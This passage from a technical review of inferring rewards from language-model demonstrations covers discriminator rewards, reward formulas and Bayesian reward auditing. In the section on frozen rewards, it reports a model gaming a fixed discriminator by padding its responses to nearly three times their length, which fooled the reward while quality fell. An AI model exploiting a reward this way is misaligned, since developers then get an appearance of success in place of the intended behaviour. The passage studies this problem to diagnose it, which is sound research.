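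PARED's best result also doesn't seem to come from closer imitation. When Wiliński and colleagues applied it to the fine-tuned Qwen model, the judge rated the responses higher, but a standard measure of the distance between the model's features and the demonstrators' rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may favor certain styles or longer responses.

They also used a PARED reward to choose among 16 responses from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The chosen response beat a random one from the same set in 58.2% of comparisons. For the adult audience, the figure was 54.1%, which is within the margin of error of 50%. Yet the discriminators picked out the demonstration 87.5% of the time when given one demonstration and one GPT-OSS response.

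One explanation is that the 16 responses were too similar for any reward to find a much better one. Another is that the discriminator had learned to recognize which model wrote a response, the problem that worried Sun and van der Schaar. Wiliński and colleagues checked this by having GPT-5.1 write both sets of responses, one with the instructions for demonstrations and one without. The discriminator's success rate fell to 67.6%, so much of its earlier success seems to have depended on which model wrote the response. But GPT-5.1's ordinary responses may be better than those of GPT-OSS, in which case part of the fall reflects a smaller difference in quality.

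### When the reward stops changing

An inferred reward should still be useful after the inference is finished. Wiliński and colleagues tested this by fitting the discriminator once, freezing it, and training the fine-tuned Qwen model on it.

The frozen reward had large positive weights on length. During training, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator rated the model's response as more typical of the demonstrations than an actual demonstration in about 92% of comparisons. But the judge preferred the model to the original in only 58.1% of comparisons, down from 79.0% before this training. When Wiliński and colleagues kept refitting the discriminator instead, responses averaged 648 tokens at the end and the model won 85.8% of the judge's comparisons.

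Removing length from the features worked almost as well as refitting. Without it, the frozen reward achieved 83.7% and the refitted one 84.6%. A developer who noticed the weights on length could therefore have prevented the problem, which is a good argument for rewards that people can read. But length is easy to suspect, and a neural network that takes the whole response as input could reward a feature nobody has thought of. The KL penalty was also weak (β = 0.01), and a stronger one might have limited the growth.

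Refitting solves the training problem but gives up some of what makes inverse reinforcement learning attractive. The refitted discriminator only has to distinguish the demonstrations from the current model's responses. Once the demonstrations and responses have the same averages for all the features, their squares and their products, the best discriminator gives every response a probability of one half, so the reward is constant and therefore degenerate. The discriminator ended close to this point in the run that won 85.8% of comparisons, where it could pick out the demonstration only about 54% of the time.

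The same thing happens in Syed and Schapire's game, where the contrast disappears as the apprentice catches up with the expert. The trained model may be good, but the final reward is of little use for training another model or for finding out what the demonstrators wanted. The frozen reward could serve those purposes, but the model learned to exploit it.

### Tasks with a right answer

Most of these experiments rely on a judge model. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) instead uses tasks whose answers a program can check, but does not use that program in training. The tasks are multiplying four-digit numbers, writing an arithmetic expression that reaches a target, and turning a text description of a molecule into its chemical formula.

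Their discriminator is itself a language model. Its input is a question and an answer, without the reasoning behind the answer, and it estimates the probability D that the answer is a reference answer rather than one from the model being trained. This probability is the only reward for a correctly formatted response. Both models keep learning, as in PARED.

On multiplication, models trained with discriminators of 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters were as accurate as a model trained with a reward for correct answers. On the arithmetic expressions, a discriminator with 32 billion parameters led to better results than the true reward after 4,000 training steps. Smaller discriminators did worse on this task. The comparison isn't quite even, because Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues trained their method for longer than the alternatives, on the grounds that it has to learn its reward during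 training.

This is the best evidence so far that contrast alone can train a model well, and the tasks help explain why it worked. The answer to a multiplication is a number, so it has almost no style for a discriminator to recognise. All the reference answers are correct, so the model can't learn a demonstrator's bad habits from them. Under these conditions, the model's answers can keep passing for reference answers only if they are correct. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, however, the demonstrators are wrong at four steps out of five, and a discriminator trained on their responses would reward "unknown".

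Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues also trained a model to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, given only the title. Scientists had more trouble telling its abstracts from real ones than they did with abstracts from leading commercial models. That is an achievement, but the model was rewarded for writing abstracts that pass for real ones, and the test doesn't show whether the proposed research makes sense.

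A discriminator can also become so good at recognising generated answers that they all get a reward close to zero, leaving the model nothing to learn from. To avoid this, the method skips updates to the discriminator when its accuracy rises above a threshold. The reward is thus most informative when the model's answers vary in how easily the discriminator can tell them from demonstrations.

### Three rewards from one discriminator

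Sun and van der Schaar, Wiliński and colleagues, and Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues all turn a discriminator's probability into a reward, but they use different formulas. The table compares them for responses that are more or less typical of the demonstrator:

| Demonstrator's probability divided by the model's | D | log D | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.1 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 |
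| 9 | 0.9 | −0.11 | 2.20 |
| 999 | 0.999 | −0.001 | 6.91 |

All three rank the responses in the same order, so the top response in a set would be the same under each, but training with them can still produce different models. If a developer freezes the discriminator and trains the model it was fitted to, with a KL penalty of β = 1 towards that same model, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r) and rescales, as the previous section showed.

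If the reward is the log odds, exp(r) is the demonstrator's probability divided by the starting model's, so the new model reproduces the demonstrator exactly. If the reward is D, exp(r) always lies between 1 and e, so the odds between two responses can change by a factor of at most 2.7, and the new model stays much closer to the starting model. If the reward is log D, it mainly discourages responses that are unlike the demonstrations and hardly distinguishes between the last two rows.

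Choosing one of these formulas therefore involves an assumption about how strongly the demonstrator prefers her responses, which the ranking alone doesn't determine. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues used D because it made training more stable. The log odds have no upper limit, so a single unusual response can dominate an update.

### Recovering a reward that the researchers know

A good way to test a method for inferring a fine-tuned model's objective is to use a model whose reward is known. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several small language models to be less toxic, using a toxicity classifier as the reward and a KL penalty for diverging from the original model. They then tried to infer the reward from the results.

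For each prompt, Bou, Patel and colleagues collected one completion from the fine-tuned model and one from the original. They assumed the reward is a weighted sum θ·φ(y), where φ(y) is a list of numbers that the language model uses internally to represent the text y. They fitted the weights θ with the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the difference between the two rewards matters, and treated the fine-tuned model's completion as the preferred one in every pair. They divided the data into five rounds, starting with a normal prior on the weights centred on zero and using the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

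After five rounds, the inferred reward for Llama 3.2 1B ranked the fine-tuned completion above the original one in about 75% of pairs. The original model was then trained on the average reward under the posterior. With the reward from the first round, it avoided toxic language by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text and became about as non-toxic as it did with the true reward.

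An inferred reward can thus replace the real one, at least for the same base model and similar prompts, where ambiguity does the least harm. The fragments show what can happen when training leads to outputs unlike those in the pairs. Neither of the two models usually writes fragments, so the pairs contain little evidence about how bad they are.

### What a narrower posterior shows

Bou, Patel and colleagues attribute the improvement to a narrower posterior. They measure its width by the logarithm of the determinant of its covariance matrix, which falls as the range of plausible weights shrinks. This log determinant was −196 when they fitted the reward in a single round and −897 after five rounds. Accuracy on pairs hardly differed, at 76.0% with one round and 75.2% with five. They conclude that the extra rounds removed ambiguity that can't be seen from accuracy alone.

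A narrower posterior can still leave the reward ambiguous, however. Suppose a reward has two weights, one for politeness and one for accuracy, each with a prior variance of 1. The fine-tuned model is more polite than the original but equally accurate on every prompt. Accuracy cancels in every comparison, so the posterior for its weight is the same as the prior. If the data reduce the variance of the politeness weight to 0.01, the log determinant falls from 0 to −4.6 even though the analyst has learned nothing about the accuracy weight. The average reward gives accuracy a weight of zero because its prior mean is zero. A model trained on that reward could sacrifice any amount of accuracy for a little more politeness.

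Features that always change together cause a subtler problem. Suppose fine-tuning makes each response more polite and also longer, by the same amount on both scales. The data then determine only the sum of the two weights. Bou, Patel and colleagues approximate the posterior with a separate normal distribution for each weight, which can't represent the case where one weight is high but we don't know which. If the evidence is strong enough, this approximation gives a variance of 0.01 for each weight when the true variance is about 0.5. (These numbers assume a normal likelihood with 99 times as much information about the sum as the prior has about each weight.) The approximate posterior therefore looks narrow where the reward is ambiguous.

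The reported figures also reflect less narrowing than their size suggests. Llama 3.2 1B represents text with 2,048 numbers, so a log determinant of −897 averages −0.44 per weight. If the prior variance was 1, a typical weight's variance fell by only about 35%. Llama 3.1 8B had a log determinant of −1,285, but it uses 4,096 numbers, so the average is −0.31. If both models had the same prior variance, the posterior narrowed less per weight in the larger one, although Bou, Patel and colleagues count the −1,285 as a sign that larger models make the reward easier to identify.

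Dividing the data into rounds also can't add information, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of each pair, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. An exact calculation would give the same posterior after five rounds as after one round with all the pairs. If the single-round fit used the same pairs, its wider posterior must come from the approximation or from fewer optimisation steps. If it used fewer pairs, the comparison only shows that more data narrow the posterior.

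Narrowing also can't have directly stopped the model from writing fragments, because training used only the average reward and ignored its variance. The later rounds probably helped because they used more pairs, which made the average more accurate.

The variance is still useful as a warning. Bou, Patel and colleagues added irrelevant keywords to some of the prompts and found that high reward variance identified the affected completions with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The toxicity classifier's score reached at most 0.58. An analyst could learn more from the posterior by looking at its width in each direction instead of the total. With an exact posterior, the accuracy weight in the example would still have its full prior variance, so she would know to collect data on accuracy next.

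### Pairs that the reward gets wrong

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, also compare a detoxified model with its original, using 20,000 pairs for each model family. Their method, failure-aware IRL, is meant to reduce the ambiguity. It finds pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or nearly equally, and trains an additional part of the reward to separate them more clearly. When they retrained a small model on the resulting reward, about 6% of its completions were toxic, compared with 9% for a standard inferred reward and 4% for the true reward.

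They also measured how far each inferred reward was from the true one, after removing differences in scale and zero point. These are the results for the maximum-entropy versions:

| Method | AUC for classifying completions | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Difficult pairs found with toxicity labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Difficult pairs found from the reward's own scores | 0.922 | 0.822 |

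The version that finds difficult pairs without labels is the best classifier but the furthest from the true reward. The paper's text calls it the closest, which contradicts these numbers. A reward can evidently get better at telling two models apart while describing less accurately what the fine-tuned model was trained to do.

Patel and colleagues prove that demanding a larger margin on difficult pairs shrinks the set of feasible rewards. But in their linear setting, any reward that meets the ordinary margins can meet the larger ones after rescaling, so the stricter margins don't rule out any ranking of completions. The theorem also holds even if the extra constraints are wrong. A pair may be difficult because the fine-tuned model's completion is in fact more toxic, and demanding a larger margin there makes the reward less accurate. Such pairs can be identified with toxicity labels but not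 from the reward's own scores.
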